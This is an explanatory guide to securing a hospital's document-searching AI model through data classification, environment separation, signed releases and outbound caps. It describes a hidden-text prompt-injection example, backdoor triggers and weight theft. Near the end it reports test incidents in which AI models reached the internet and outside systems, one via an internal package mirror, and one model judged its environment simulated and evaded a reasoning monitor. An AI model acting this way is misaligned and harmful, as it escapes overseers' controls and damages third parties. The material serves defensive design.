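# Secure-by-design practice for generative AI systems: separated environments, access control and audit logs

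## What a generative AI system is made of and what secure by design asks of it

A generative AI system is an application that produces text, images or other content with a model that has learned from large amounts of data. For organisations that work with documents, the model is usually a large language model (LLM), a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. To be useful to a hospital or a ministry, the model needs an interface for staff, filters, an index of the organisation's documents, connections to other software, and logs, which together with the model make up the system. Access is harder to control in such a system because one program may hold, or be able to fetch, records that no single employee is allowed to see.

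"Secure by design" means making security a requirement from the first design decision and turning it on by default, so that users do not have to add it. In an invented example, a hospital group's 5,000 staff send an internal assistant 100,000 prompts a day, about 20 each. (A prompt is the text a user gives the system.) The assistant searches the group's documents and runs on a model that the group has fine-tuned, which means that engineers trained an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data, here examples of the group's own clinical writing.

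### One prompt, from question to answer

A nurse on a cardiology ward signs in and asks what dose of an anticoagulant the ward protocol gives for patients with poor kidney function. The interface sends her question and identity to an input filter. The filter is code or a small classifier that blocks requests that look malicious or are unrelated to the hospital's work.

The question then goes to the document search. The hospital has already cut its documents into passages and turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system turns the question into a vector too, finds the passages closest to it and adds them to the text it sends to the model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It lets the assistant answer from a protocol that the pharmacy changed yesterday, which the model cannot have learned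 in training.

The model therefore receives one long text made up of the hospital's standing instructions, the passages and the nurse's question. Markers separate the parts, but they all arrive through the same channel, and attackers exploit this. The model writes an answer (using a trained model this way is called inference), an output filter checks it for sensitive details, and the nurse reads it. If she had asked the assistant to email the protocol to a colleague, the system would also have called a plugin, a connector to the mail server or another application. A model that acts through such tools is called an agent. The system records each step in the log.

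These parts and their order come from *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024), a guide by ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency. ANSSI offers the arrangement as an example and warns that some systems lack some of the parts. It also points out that the text the model received differs from what the nurse typed, and that an investigator will need both.

### Training, deployment and production

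ANSSI divides the life of a generative AI system into three phases. In training, engineers select data and use it to produce the model's weights, the numbers the model learns. The weights are stored in ordinary files, so anyone who copies those files has the model. The hospital starts from an existing model, so its training phase consists of fine-tuning. In deployment, developers connect the model to the interface, the index and the filters, then test the system and release it. In production, staff use it.

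The phases form a cycle. When the assistant's answers become outdated or its quality drops, the hospital returns to the first phase, though ANSSI notes that retraining usually repeats only the fine-tuning or the alignment, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. Different people work in each phase. The engineers who fine-tune the model need the training examples but have no need to read current conversations, while the nurse needs answers and should never have access to the weights. The phases can also run in different places, for example training in a public cloud and the rest on the hospital's own machines, so each phase can have its own environment, meaning its own machines, networks, storage, accounts and credentials.

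Other bodies divide the cycle slightly differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose catalogues of security controls many organisations use, lists training, deployment and maintenance in an outline from January (NIST, 2026). The difference matters little for the hospital, except that "maintenance" is a useful reminder that somebody has to look after a model once it is running.

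### What can leak

ANSSI sorts attacks into three classes taken from CNIL, the French data protection authority. In manipulation, an attacker uses malicious requests to hijack the behaviour of a system in production. In infection, an attacker alters the training data or plants a backdoor before the system goes into production. In exfiltration, an attacker steals information from a system in production, which is the obvious concern for an organisation with sensitive data.

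The first is training data. A model can reproduce passages of the text it learned from, which ANSSI calls "regurgitation", and the agency advises assuming that anyone with access to a trained model could get at its training data. It also considers a model as sensitive as the data it was trained on. If the hospital's fine-tuning examples included psychiatric letters, any porter or receptionist allowed to use the assistant might be able to extract part of one.

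Retrieved documents can leak without any attacker. If the search runs under a technical account that can open everything, a receptionist who asks about a colleague's sick leave can get a summary of the personnel file. Other software usually prevents this with an access control list (ACL), which names the users and groups allowed to open a document. Most large organisations use role-based access control (RBAC) instead of listing people individually. Administrators grant permissions to roles, such as nurse or auditor, and assign people to those roles. The assistant has to apply the same restrictions to its answers, or users could get restricted information by asking for it.

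Prompts and answers are sensitive because clinicians type in patients' names and symptoms. At 100,000 prompts a day, the hospital accumulates about three million a month in temporary storage and logs. If engineers later retrain the model on them, a nurse's question becomes training data, with the same weaknesses as any other training data.

The weights are the last of the four. A thief who copies them gets the model and can try to recover some of the training data without facing the hospital's filters or appearing in its logs. One method is membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training set. If the records come from a clinic that treats a single disease, a positive result reveals the patient's diagnosis. ANSSI adds that knowing the weights helps an attacker prepare other attacks.

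Manipulation and infection are often routes to these same four things. The most important kind of manipulation for an assistant that searches documents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a referral letter from an outside clinic might contain, in white type on a white page, an instruction to add the patient's full history to the answer as part of a web link. The hospital files the letter, and weeks later a doctor asks a question and the search fetches it. The instruction then reaches the model through the same channel as the doctor's question, although the attacker never had an account. Infection takes longer because the attacker must first get at the training data or the development machines. The attacker may then, for example, train the model to give a certain response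 only when it reads a particular phrase.

ANSSI gives six examples of attack paths, and only one goes through the user input field. The others start from a poisoned data source, the development environment, an outside testing service, an external resource that the system consults, and a plugin. A team that only filters users' questions leaves these five open. Because the paths are examples, they don't show how often each kind of attack occurs.

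### Secure by design

The term "secure by design" was used for ordinary software before anyone applied it to language models. In November 2023, the British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, extended it to AI in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 16 other countries, including ANSSI, also signed. The guidelines build on three principles from earlier software guidance: makers take ownership of security outcomes for their customers, they are unusually transparent and accountable, and their leadership treats secure design as a business priority. The agencies want security to be a core requirement throughout a system's life cycle, from design to operation and maintenance.

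In practice, secure by design mainly asks the provider to take responsibility for an AI system's risks, because users generally cannot see enough of the system, or do not know enough, to judge them. The most secure setting should be the default, and users should have to opt in to riskier capabilities. The provider has to tell users about any remaining risks and advise them how to use the system safely.

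Under this rule, the hospital group is a user of the model it started from, entitled to make demands of the supplier, and also the provider to its own 5,000 staff. It would therefore break the rule by giving staff an assistant that can search every file and a memo asking them not to look up their colleagues. It would comply by giving them an assistant that ships with the email plugin switched off and opens for each person only what that person could already open.

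NCSC and CISA acknowledge that secure by design takes significant resources but argue, without giving figures, that it saves costly redesign later. There is reason to believe this for language models, because training data is hard to remove from them. A hospital can add a filter or tighten an access list in an afternoon after launch, but the dependable way to remove one patient's letter from the weights is to train the model again without it. ANSSI accordingly wants the risk analysis done before the training phase. Its guide and the 2023 guidelines offer the considered advice of specialists but contain no trials of the measures, and ANSSI ties its recommendations to the threats known in April 2024.

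### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

Some safeguards are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code makes the check and always gives the same answer for the same user and document. When the nurse's search turns up a personnel file, the program checks the file's access list and drops the file because her role is not on it. Other safeguards are probabilistic because they depend on a model or classifier, which is sometimes wrong. Examples are an output filter that looks for patient details and an instruction to the model to keep salaries confidential.

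The names can mislead, because a classifier with fixed settings may well return the same verdict each time it sees the same text. It is unreliable as a barrier because its verdict depends on the wording, which the attacker chooses, whereas rephrasing a question does not change whether the nurse is on the access list.

Some invented figures show what this means at the hospital's scale. Suppose that, with no check, one in 1,000 of its 100,000 daily prompts would reveal something the user isn't allowed to see. A filter that catches 99% of these 100 prompts still lets one through every day. If it also wrongly stops 1% of harmless prompts, it blocks about 1,000 requests a day, and staff will soon press for a looser setting. A determined attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ,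 which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer, but the hospital can cut off an attacker it notices early.

Deterministic controls can also fail. If somebody mistakenly puts "all staff" on the access list of the salary folder, the code will always let every employee see the salaries. But an administrator can read the list and correct the mistake, and the correction will keep working. There is no comparable way to read a classifier and find the sentence that will fool it.

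Deterministic controls only work when there is something definite to check, such as the name and access list of a document in the index. A fact that the model learned in training has neither, and ANSSI states that the structure of neural networks makes it impossible to manage users' access rights to training data. Access rights can be managed for documents that the system fetches in production, as far as the storage software supports it. As a fairly strict rule, designers should therefore keep information that only some users may see in the index, where code can guard it, and out of the model's weights. Filters then serve as a second line of defence, which is the role ANSSI gives them.

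Investigators face the same uncertainty after an incident. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop found that a team may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, and that ordinary monitoring of networks and devices may miss prompt injection. These are practitioners' reports without measurements behind them, but they fit what one would expect from how the systems work.

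### Official guidance in December 2026

The 2023 guidelines and the ANSSI guide are finished, but much of the newer American work is still unfinished. Of that work, a planned control overlay would suit the hospital best. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an overlay as a way to customise SP 800-53, the agency's general catalogue of security controls, for a particular technology. NIST plans one for organisations that adapt and use a language-model assistant, which is almost exactly the hospital's situation.

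NIST has not yet published the overlay for generative AI assistants. It originally planned to issue a first public draft, for one use case, early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it promised two drafts by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. One was an overview and the other an overlay for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts machine failures or ranks job applicants. The overlay for generative AI was third in line, and the whole series was to be final in 2027 if resources allowed. On 2 December 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, and the assistant overlay was still a "proposed use case".

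The page's title follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST renamed the project on 20 October to comply. Under the order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", but they don't have to alter earlier documents. The new term is defined to cover the same technologies, so an "SI system" in a recent NIST publication may be an ordinary chatbot, and anyone searching for guidance has to try both names. SI was also already the prefix of a family of controls in SP 800-53, such as SI-04, system monitoring.

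Other drafts deal with related problems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them; NIST published the draft on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. NIST's announcement (2026) emphasises attacks on agents, which take up little of ANSSI's guide. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), a preliminary draft, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Another draft, SP 800-239, covers AI data centres and, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, deals mostly with the duties of operators. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the agency's incident-response guidelines among the areas for future work.

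NIST describes the overlays as voluntary, so the hospital breaks no rule by going ahead without one, but it will have to tailor the general catalogue itself. In the January outline, NIST assumes that an organisation already has the controls for a system of "moderate" impact, the middle of three levels in federal practice. A hospital whose assistant informs treatment should check that assumption before it borrows anything else.

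## Classifying the data and mapping where it goes

The hospital group cannot choose controls for its assistant until it knows which data the assistant will handle and how much harm each kind could cause if the wrong people obtained it. It therefore sets levels of sensitivity, labels its files, lists every data set the system uses and decides which machines may process each level. It has to do this, and the rest of the risk analysis, before fine-tuning.

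### Levels and labels

Data classification means sorting data into levels by how much harm its disclosure would do, and setting rules for each level. The hospital uses four levels. Public data, such as visiting hours, can go anywhere. Internal data, such as ward protocols, is open to all 5,000 staff. Confidential data, such as personnel files and supplier contracts, is open only to named groups. Patient data is anything that identifies a patient, even an appointment list. Harvard's levels go up to five, but each extra level gives a busy secretary another distinction to get right.

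A sensitivity label records a file's classification level in a form that software can read. In Microsoft's office software, for example, a person can pick the label, a program can apply it automatically, or an administrator can set a default.

A file's classification level does not always determine what staff may do with it. UCSF (2023), the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, cleared its internal assistant, Versa, for all of its own data, including identifiable patient records. Staff still need approval from a research ethics board before they enter patient records from the city's health department, its general hospital or the veterans' health service. Those records are no more sensitive than UCSF's own, but they belong to other organizations. The hospital's labels therefore need to show who owns the data as well as its level.

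### What belongs on the map

ANSSI wants the project team to map the data in each phase while it is still designing the system. The hospital lists the fine-tuning examples for training, the test questions for deployment, and the document index, prompts and answers for production. ANSSI suggests the map can also cover the weights, and Harvard's *Managing Generative AI Systems* treats logs and any context an assistant keeps between conversations the same way. For each entry, the hospital records the highest classification level it contains, its owner, its location, who can open it and when it must be deleted.

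Teams can easily overlook data flows smaller than the document store, such as search queries. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built into its patient records. Doctors wanted it to search the medical literature. Queries to an outside search engine could have leaked patient details, so the team stored a selection of articles inside the hospital for the assistant to search. The index of the hospital's own procedures, however, is in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the assistant searches it by sending the query there as a vector. Griot and colleagues state that no patient data leaves the network during this search, but that is true only if the queries don't describe a patient.

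Feedback also needs to be classified. Saint-Luc's doctors could comment on the answers, and the comments printed in the paper mention one patient's chemotherapy drug and include a letter's date, which the researchers blacked out. The paper also states that nothing persists beyond a session, yet the interface lists earlier conversations, and the team later sorted conversations by their opening messages, so some prompts must be stored. This may only be loose wording, but a data map based on that statement would leave out the stored prompts. Test sets need to be classified too, because the easiest way to get realistic test questions is to copy real ones.

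### An answer takes the level of its sources

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a sheet that the US National Security Agency issued with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of three other countries, gives a rule for outputs. In general, they should have the same classification as the input data. For an assistant that searches documents, the input has to mean everything the model received, since any of it can surface in the answer. If L is the level and the search fetched *k* passages, then

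L(answer) = max{L(question), L(passage 1), …, L(passage *k*)}.

Suppose a nurse's question about an anticoagulant brings back nine passages from ward protocols and one from a confidential incident report. The answer is then confidential, even if the model used only the protocols.

This pushes labels upward quickly. If 5% of the passages in the index are confidential and each search fetches ten, the chance that at least one is confidential is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. At 100,000 prompts a day, 40,000 answers would be labelled confidential, most of them probably harmless. The real share would be lower, because the formula treats passages as independent and passages on one subject tend to share a level. But staff also save answers as new files, which the search then indexes. Once such answers make up a tenth of the index, with 40% of them confidential, the confidential share of the index rises from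 5% to 8.5%, and that of new answers from 40% to 59%.

Labels also move only upward in commercial software. When Microsoft's Copilot creates a document from labelled sources, the inherited label replaces a lower one, even one a person chose by hand, but never a higher one. This causes problems for ordinary office work. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center*, an analysis of 30,503 chat threads, found mostly email writing and document preparation. People write such texts to send to others, and a label that is too high interferes with that.

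The hospital can limit the damage in two ways. It can let users choose the sources before they ask, as Saint-Luc does. A nurse who switches off everything except the protocols gets an answer labelled internal, because the model received nothing else. The hospital can also let data owners lower a label after reading the text. A manager who asks how many cardiology appointments were moved in November gets a number drawn from patient records, which the rule labels as patient data. The owner can release a count of 312 to the board, but a count of one may identify someone.

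The rule can also set the label too low, because an answer can contain a sensitive fact that none of its sources state. For example, an internal list of which consultant sees each patient and an internal note of which consultant runs the HIV clinic together disclose a diagnosis that neither document contains. The rule therefore gives a minimum label, which the person who saves the answer may need to raise. At Saint-Luc, the assistant once wrote that a patient's doctors were considering palliative care. The record did not mention this, but the doctor who reported the error said it was true. The label would still have been right in that case, because the inputs were already patient data.

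### A model takes the level of its training data

ANSSI's rule that a model is as sensitive as its training data also covers any data used to retrain it. The rule has a harsher effect on weights than on answers because nobody can divide the weights into a sensitive part and a harmless part. If 20,000 fine-tuning examples include one identifiable patient letter, the weights file and every backup and test copy count as patient data. Harvard Medical School's *Guidance and tools for secure, ethical use of AI at HMS* similarly applies its limits on what staff may enter into a tool to the data they use to build or train a model.

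The two inheritance rules would make the assistant useless if the hospital applied both literally. The weights contribute to every answer, so if they contained patient data, even a reply about the car park would count as patient data. The NSA sheet refers only to input data, so it does not require this. The hospital can avoid the problem by keeping restricted information out of the weights, as ANSSI recommends.

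A model can reproduce only some of its training text, but engineers cannot reliably tell in advance which part, so ANSSI's rule is a sensible precaution. Masking the data may lower its classification level. NSA and its partners recommend replacing sensitive details with realistic invented ones, so that engineers can train on the data without seeing the originals. ANSSI warns that attackers can sometimes identify the original people from anonymised or synthetic data, for example by comparing it with other data sets. The hospital should therefore treat a masked letter as patient data until a named person has reviewed it and lowered its label.

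### Choosing where each level may go

The table applies these rules to the hospital's assistant.

| | Public | Internal | Confidential | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Visiting hours | Ward protocol | Personnel file | Discharge letter |
| Fine-tuning examples | Yes | Yes | No | Only letters rewritten about invented patients |
| Test set | Yes | Yes | Invented files only | Invented patients only |
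| Document index | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access lists | No; the assistant fetches records for one patient at a time |
| Stored prompts, answers and logs | As patient data | As patient data | As patient data | As patient data |
| Permitted machines | Outside service under contract | Outside service under contract | Dedicated or certified cloud | The group's own |

The row for prompts and logs is the same in every column because the hospital can't check by hand which of 100,000 daily prompts name a patient. The whole assistant therefore has to meet the standard of the last column. The cheaper hosting in the other columns is useful only for separate tools, such as one that translates leaflets.

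No column allows public chatbots, though institutions disagree on this. NEOMED's *Generative AI Usage Guidelines*, from a medical university in Ohio, permit them for public data. Harvard Medical School bars them from its work even for public data, because no Harvard agreement covers them. The stricter rule is easier to follow, since nobody has to classify a prompt before typing it. Checking whether staff obey it falls to device monitoring.

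Saint-Luc made the same choice for patient data. As a rule, it hosts medical applications on its own site, and its data protection assessment confirmed that no patient data would leave the hospital. Only non-patient administrative documents sit in a private area of Azure. The model, Qwen3-235B, runs on one server that cost $400,000 and handles about two requests a second. If the hospital group's 100,000 daily prompts arrive within ten hours, that is 2.8 a second, so the group needs at least two such servers. It may need less capacity at first, since Saint-Luc's 1,028 users sent only about 130 messages a day over five months. Griot and colleagues also estimate that smaller models, good enough for many search and summary tasks, run on hardware costing under $50,000.

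Other hospitals send patient data to outside firms. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot in an academic pediatric medical center* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that Boston Children's Hospital opened to its staff in December 2023. The chatbot sends patient data unaltered, over encrypted connections, to OpenAI models on Azure. A business associate agreement, the contract that American health privacy law requires when an outside firm handles patient data, covers the processing. According to the paper, Azure does not store the queries, but the hospital keeps the conversations in an encrypted database, so its own log is the largest store of patient data in the system.

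ANSSI's 2024 advice seems to forbid this. It says that organisations must never send sensitive data, including personal details, passwords, and contractual and financial information, to third-party services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or DeepL. ANSSI's reasons were that most such services used customers' data to improve their models, and that customers could only trust the provider to keep their data confidential and separate from other customers' data.

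Contracts have since dealt with much of the first problem. UCSF reports that its terms forbid model vendors to train on Versa data or keep it beyond the session. Dartmouth notes that Anthropic does not train future models on its staff's conversations with Claude. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Administrative Staff Policy on Generative AI (GAI) Use* allows university contracts and unpublished financial statements in ChatGPT Edu, although ANSSI's list excludes this kind of information from ChatGPT. Arnett reports in the trade magazine 24x7 that vendors are also starting to sell versions for healthcare.

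Approval still depends on the data's classification level, and institutions set different limits. Michigan State University's *Interim Guidance on Data Uses and Risks of Generative AI* allows institutional data in Copilot under its enterprise terms but does not approve health records or payment card data. Dartmouth requires a security review before its most sensitive data goes into Claude. Harvard Medical School's limit for Copilot is one level lower for meetings than for other work, and it approves no AI tool for its highest level. Anyone copying another institution's list should therefore check which contract and use it covers.

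ANSSI's second reason still applies. The accounts of vendors' terms come from customers, who cannot inspect a vendor's storage to confirm a deletion. A contract gives the hospital a promise and the ability to sue if the vendor breaks it. At Saint-Luc, the model and the main search run inside the hospital's network and need no internet connection, so engineers can block outgoing traffic and test the block. But a hospital with its own server also has to patch and secure it, and a small hospital may do that worse than a large cloud provider.

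ANSSI allows for options between a public chatbot and on-premises servers. For sensitive data in a public cloud, it recommends a provider with SecNumCloud, a French qualification whose requirements ANSSI publishes. If a provider does the training, ANSSI wants the customer to ensure encryption, isolation from other customers and secure deletion, which are useful clauses for any contract. For the hospital group, with 5,000 staff and prompts full of patient data, its own servers are the better choice. A smaller hospital could reasonably choose a contract like Boston's, as long as it includes its own log in its data map.

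### Missing and outdated labels

All these rules depend on correct labels, which people often omit. The US Department of Defense requires a block on the first page of sensitive but unclassified documents, giving their category, origin and any limits on distribution. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026) notes that the department's own organisations reviewed more than 48,000 documents from 2023 and 26,000 from 2024 and reported the block missing from 9% and 11% of them, whereas the Inspector General's auditors found it missing from 48% of the 300 documents they examined for a 2023 report.

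The 300 documents were not a statistical sample, so the 48% figure can't be applied to the whole department. The gap is still wide enough to raise doubts about organisations that check their own paperwork. A later review of 40 types of document, all from one originator, found that 28 had either no block or a marking the department had replaced. The other twelve all carried a restriction on distribution, which in eight cases excludes Congress. The Inspector General partly blames conflicting guidance and training. These marks are for human readers, and the department requires yearly training, so a hospital that asks untrained staff to label files has little reason to expect better results.

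The assistant needs a rule for files without a label. A secure-by-design approach would treat them as confidential until somebody has looked at them, which adds to the upward creep. Suppose the group has 400,000 files and a clerk can label one in 30 seconds. If 10% have no label, labelling them would take the clerk about 330 hours, or nine working weeks. If half have none, it would take nearly a year.

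A correct label does not help much if the folder is open to everyone. Microsoft lists the usual causes of files being shared too widely, such as sites open to the whole organisation, sharing settings that default to "everyone", and files whose permissions no longer match those of their site. Microsoft sells tools for this problem, and its list does not include how often each cause occurs. In Microsoft's products, a file also does not inherit the label of the site that contains it, and Copilot does not recognise labels on Teams chats, so text from a confidential chat can end up in an unlabelled document. Software may also ignore a correct label, as Copilot has done, but that is a failure of enforcement.

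Labels also go out of date. A tender is confidential until the group awards the contract, and the person who labelled it may have left by then. ANSSI recommends reviewing the access rights of outside AI tools regularly, for example every month, and the hospital can check labels at the same time. Somebody outside the department that owns the files can draw 300 at random, which is enough to measure a 10% error rate to within about 3.4 percentage points and to notice if the rate doubles.

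## Separating the training, deployment and inference environments

The data map shows the hospital group which machines hold patient data. The group then has to stop a fault or an intruder on one set of machines from reaching the others. ANSSI recommends a dedicated environment for each phase of the life cycle, so the group builds separate environments for training, deployment and production.

### Four kinds of isolation

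ANSSI lists four ways to separate environments. Network isolation gives each environment its own network, either with separate cables and switches or divided off by software. System isolation uses separate physical servers or separate hypervisors, the programs that run several virtual computers on one machine. Storage isolation gives each environment its own disks or, at minimum, a logical division of shared ones. The fourth method gives each environment its own user and administrator accounts and its own secrets, such as passwords and the keys programs use to identify themselves.

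Suppose an attacker takes over the laptop of an engineer who fine-tunes the model. Network isolation prevents the laptop from connecting to the production servers. System isolation protects production if the attacker goes on to seize the training server's hypervisor, because whoever controls a hypervisor controls every virtual computer on it. Without storage isolation, the attacker could read staff prompts on a disk that both environments share. Separate accounts make the engineer's stolen password useless in production. They are probably the cheapest of the four measures and the easiest to undo, since one engineer in a hurry can paste a production key into a training script.

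Separating the environments makes it harder for an attacker to move from one to another. ANSSI considers this particularly important because different people work in each phase. The hospital might have six engineers working on training and 5,000 users in production, with hardly anyone in both groups.

Suppliers' environments need the same separation. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* describes reports from April 2026 that a few outsiders had used a restricted model through a system linked to a contractor. Anthropic, the model's developer, said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. If an outside firm tests the hospital's assistant, its accounts should give access only to the deployment environment.

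The US agency NIST similarly listed separate test environments, system partitioning and exfiltration prevention in its January outline as controls it might include, although that outline is for predictive AI.

### Securing development as strictly as production

Engineers often relax the rules in development, where they experiment and install new software every week, because nothing is live yet. ANSSI recommends managing the development environment to the same level of security as production. The weights and fine-tuning examples are as sensitive there as in production. An intruder in development can also plant a backdoor by altering the model's parameters or a component's settings, and the hospital will then install it at the next release. Production defences are unlikely to stop the backdoor because it arrives through the approved release process.

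Administrators work from dedicated accounts and workstations, with credentials that expire. The hospital decides in advance which operations need approval. ANSSI's examples are retraining, changing a data set, connecting a new application and moving the system to another host. Who may approve them depends on staff roles.

Developers also need software libraries from the internet, but a secure environment should not have an open connection to it. The usual solution is a mirror, an internal server that holds copies of the libraries. The mirror becomes part of the boundary, as OpenAI learned in July 2026, and the hospital has to protect it accordingly.

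### The route from training to production

The environments cannot be completely separate, because the model has to move from one to the next. The hospital should allow only one route between them and check the model at each step.

The engineers first save the weights in a format that contains only data, such as safetensors. ANSSI wants formats like pickle forbidden, because loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. The engineers then compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. A signing service uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature that anyone with the matching public key can check. The private key has to stay outside the training environment, or an intruder there could sign their own model. A machine that reads 1 GB a second can hash a 140 GB file in less than two and a half minutes, so there is little reason to skip this step.

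In the deployment environment, testers check the signature and then attack the system. ANSSI suggests ordinary penetration tests of the web server and database, automated attacks aimed at the model, and manual attacks by specialists. Clinicians separately judge the quality of the answers. A named person outside the training team then approves one specific model file, identified by its hash. This prevents the common mistake of testing one version and installing a slightly changed one. Administrators install the approved file from a dedicated system, and the production server checks the hash before loading the model and at regular intervals afterwards. The same checks should cover scripts and other files that the system needs to run.

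ANSSI describes an attack on this process in which an attacker takes over an outside testing service and sends a false result to the release software. If a "pass" from that service triggers the release automatically, the attacker has in effect approved the model, so the hospital should have a person review the results before release.

A valid signature shows only that the file is the one the hospital tested. If someone planted a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase, and no tester types that phrase, the model will pass and receive a valid signature. The hospital therefore also has to check integrity earlier. ANSSI recommends systematically checking the signature or hash of training files throughout the training cycle. If the approval record also lists those hashes, engineers can trace a bad model to the batch of examples that corrupted it.

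Nobody should retrain the model in production. ANSSI advises against online learning, in which a model adjusts to users' input as it arrives, because this raises the risk of malfunction and poisoning. If a few dozen staff kept submitting the wrong dose as a correction, online learning might change the answer for everyone without anyone approving the change. The hospital instead retrains on a schedule, for example monthly, or when quality drops below a set level, and each new version starts again in the training environment. The hospital keeps the previous signed file so that it can restore that version within minutes.

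Transfers from production to training need as much care as transfers the other way. Engineers will want to use some of the prompts stored in production to improve the model, but a standing connection would turn the training environment into a second store of patient data. The hospital should instead have a reviewer select, rewrite and transfer individual examples.

### Test environments that reached real systems

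Several disclosures in 2026 show how isolation fails in practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reviews three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. These tests measure how well a model can break into computers, so Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that normally block such activity. An outside firm had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration left it connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

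Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers a review of 141,006 test runs in which the instructions had told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The company later found that it had missed some runs, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model read and did, and reports no further cases of similar or worse severity. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, had already criticised the company in a letter when the earliest known case was from April and the delay was three months.

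Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is plausible, since the models reached the internet through an open connection, but it is the company's own judgement. Anthropic has commissioned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

OpenAI's case shows that removing direct internet access may not be enough to isolate a test environment. In July, agents it was testing reached the internet and then the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although their environment had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out by exploiting an internal service that supplied software packages to the test machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool had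 raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In another case, from the UK AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online.

Both companies have since added layers of protection. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run such tests without internet access by default, keep access keys outside the test environment, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model leaves its permitted scope. Inside Anthropic, a classifier blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. The company's computing clusters block outbound traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have standing access to the weights, though Anthropic made most of these last changes before July. OpenAI is restricting outbound traffic to approved destinations.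 It enforces the limits for high-risk tests at two independent layers, around the individual test and around the wider cluster, and is adding controls to stop programs from changing their own network boundaries.

Neither company has published enough evidence for outsiders to judge the full set of changes, but one result favours network blocks over monitors. Anthropic replayed the incidents to a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A firewall that blocks all internet access does not read the reasoning, so the reasoning cannot mislead it.

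The hospital does not test its assistant by asking it to break into computers, so its risk is much smaller, but it can still make the same mistake. Someone might test the email plugin with an invented patient while it is connected to the real mail server, and a real colleague would receive the result. Before each round of tests, a script inside the deployment environment should try to reach the production database, the mail server and an outside address. The tests start only if every attempt fails. The script takes seconds to run and would also detect a connection that an administrator had opened and forgotten to close.

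### Limiting outbound traffic

Limiting how much data can leave the production environment makes the model's weights much harder to steal. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 140 GB. Copying them out over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes about 19 minutes. Under a cap of 1 GB a day, it takes 140 days.

The assistant can work within that cap because text is small. At 2 KB an answer, 100,000 answers come to about 200 MB a day, a fifth of the allowance. An alarm at 400 MB would, on the first day, catch a thief who used the whole cap. A thief who added only 10% to normal traffic, or 20 MB a day, would need 7,000 days, or about 19 years.

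The cap gives much less protection to smaller files, as these invented but realistic examples show.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 140 days |
| Weights rounded to half a byte each | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 35 days |
| Adapter from fine-tuning | 300 MB | 2 seconds | 7 hours |
| 100,000 letters of 5 KB | 500 MB | 4 seconds | 12 hours |

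The third row matters most for the hospital's own model. Engineers often save the result of fine-tuning as an adapter, a small file of changes to the original weights. If the hospital started from a model that anyone can download, a thief has no reason to steal the original, but the adapter contains everything the hospital added, including whatever the model retained from the training examples. A daily cap will not protect the adapter or documents. To protect them, the hospital needs to block all destinations except those on an approved list. An alarm on unusual volume also helps, since even the adapter would more than double a normal day's traffic.

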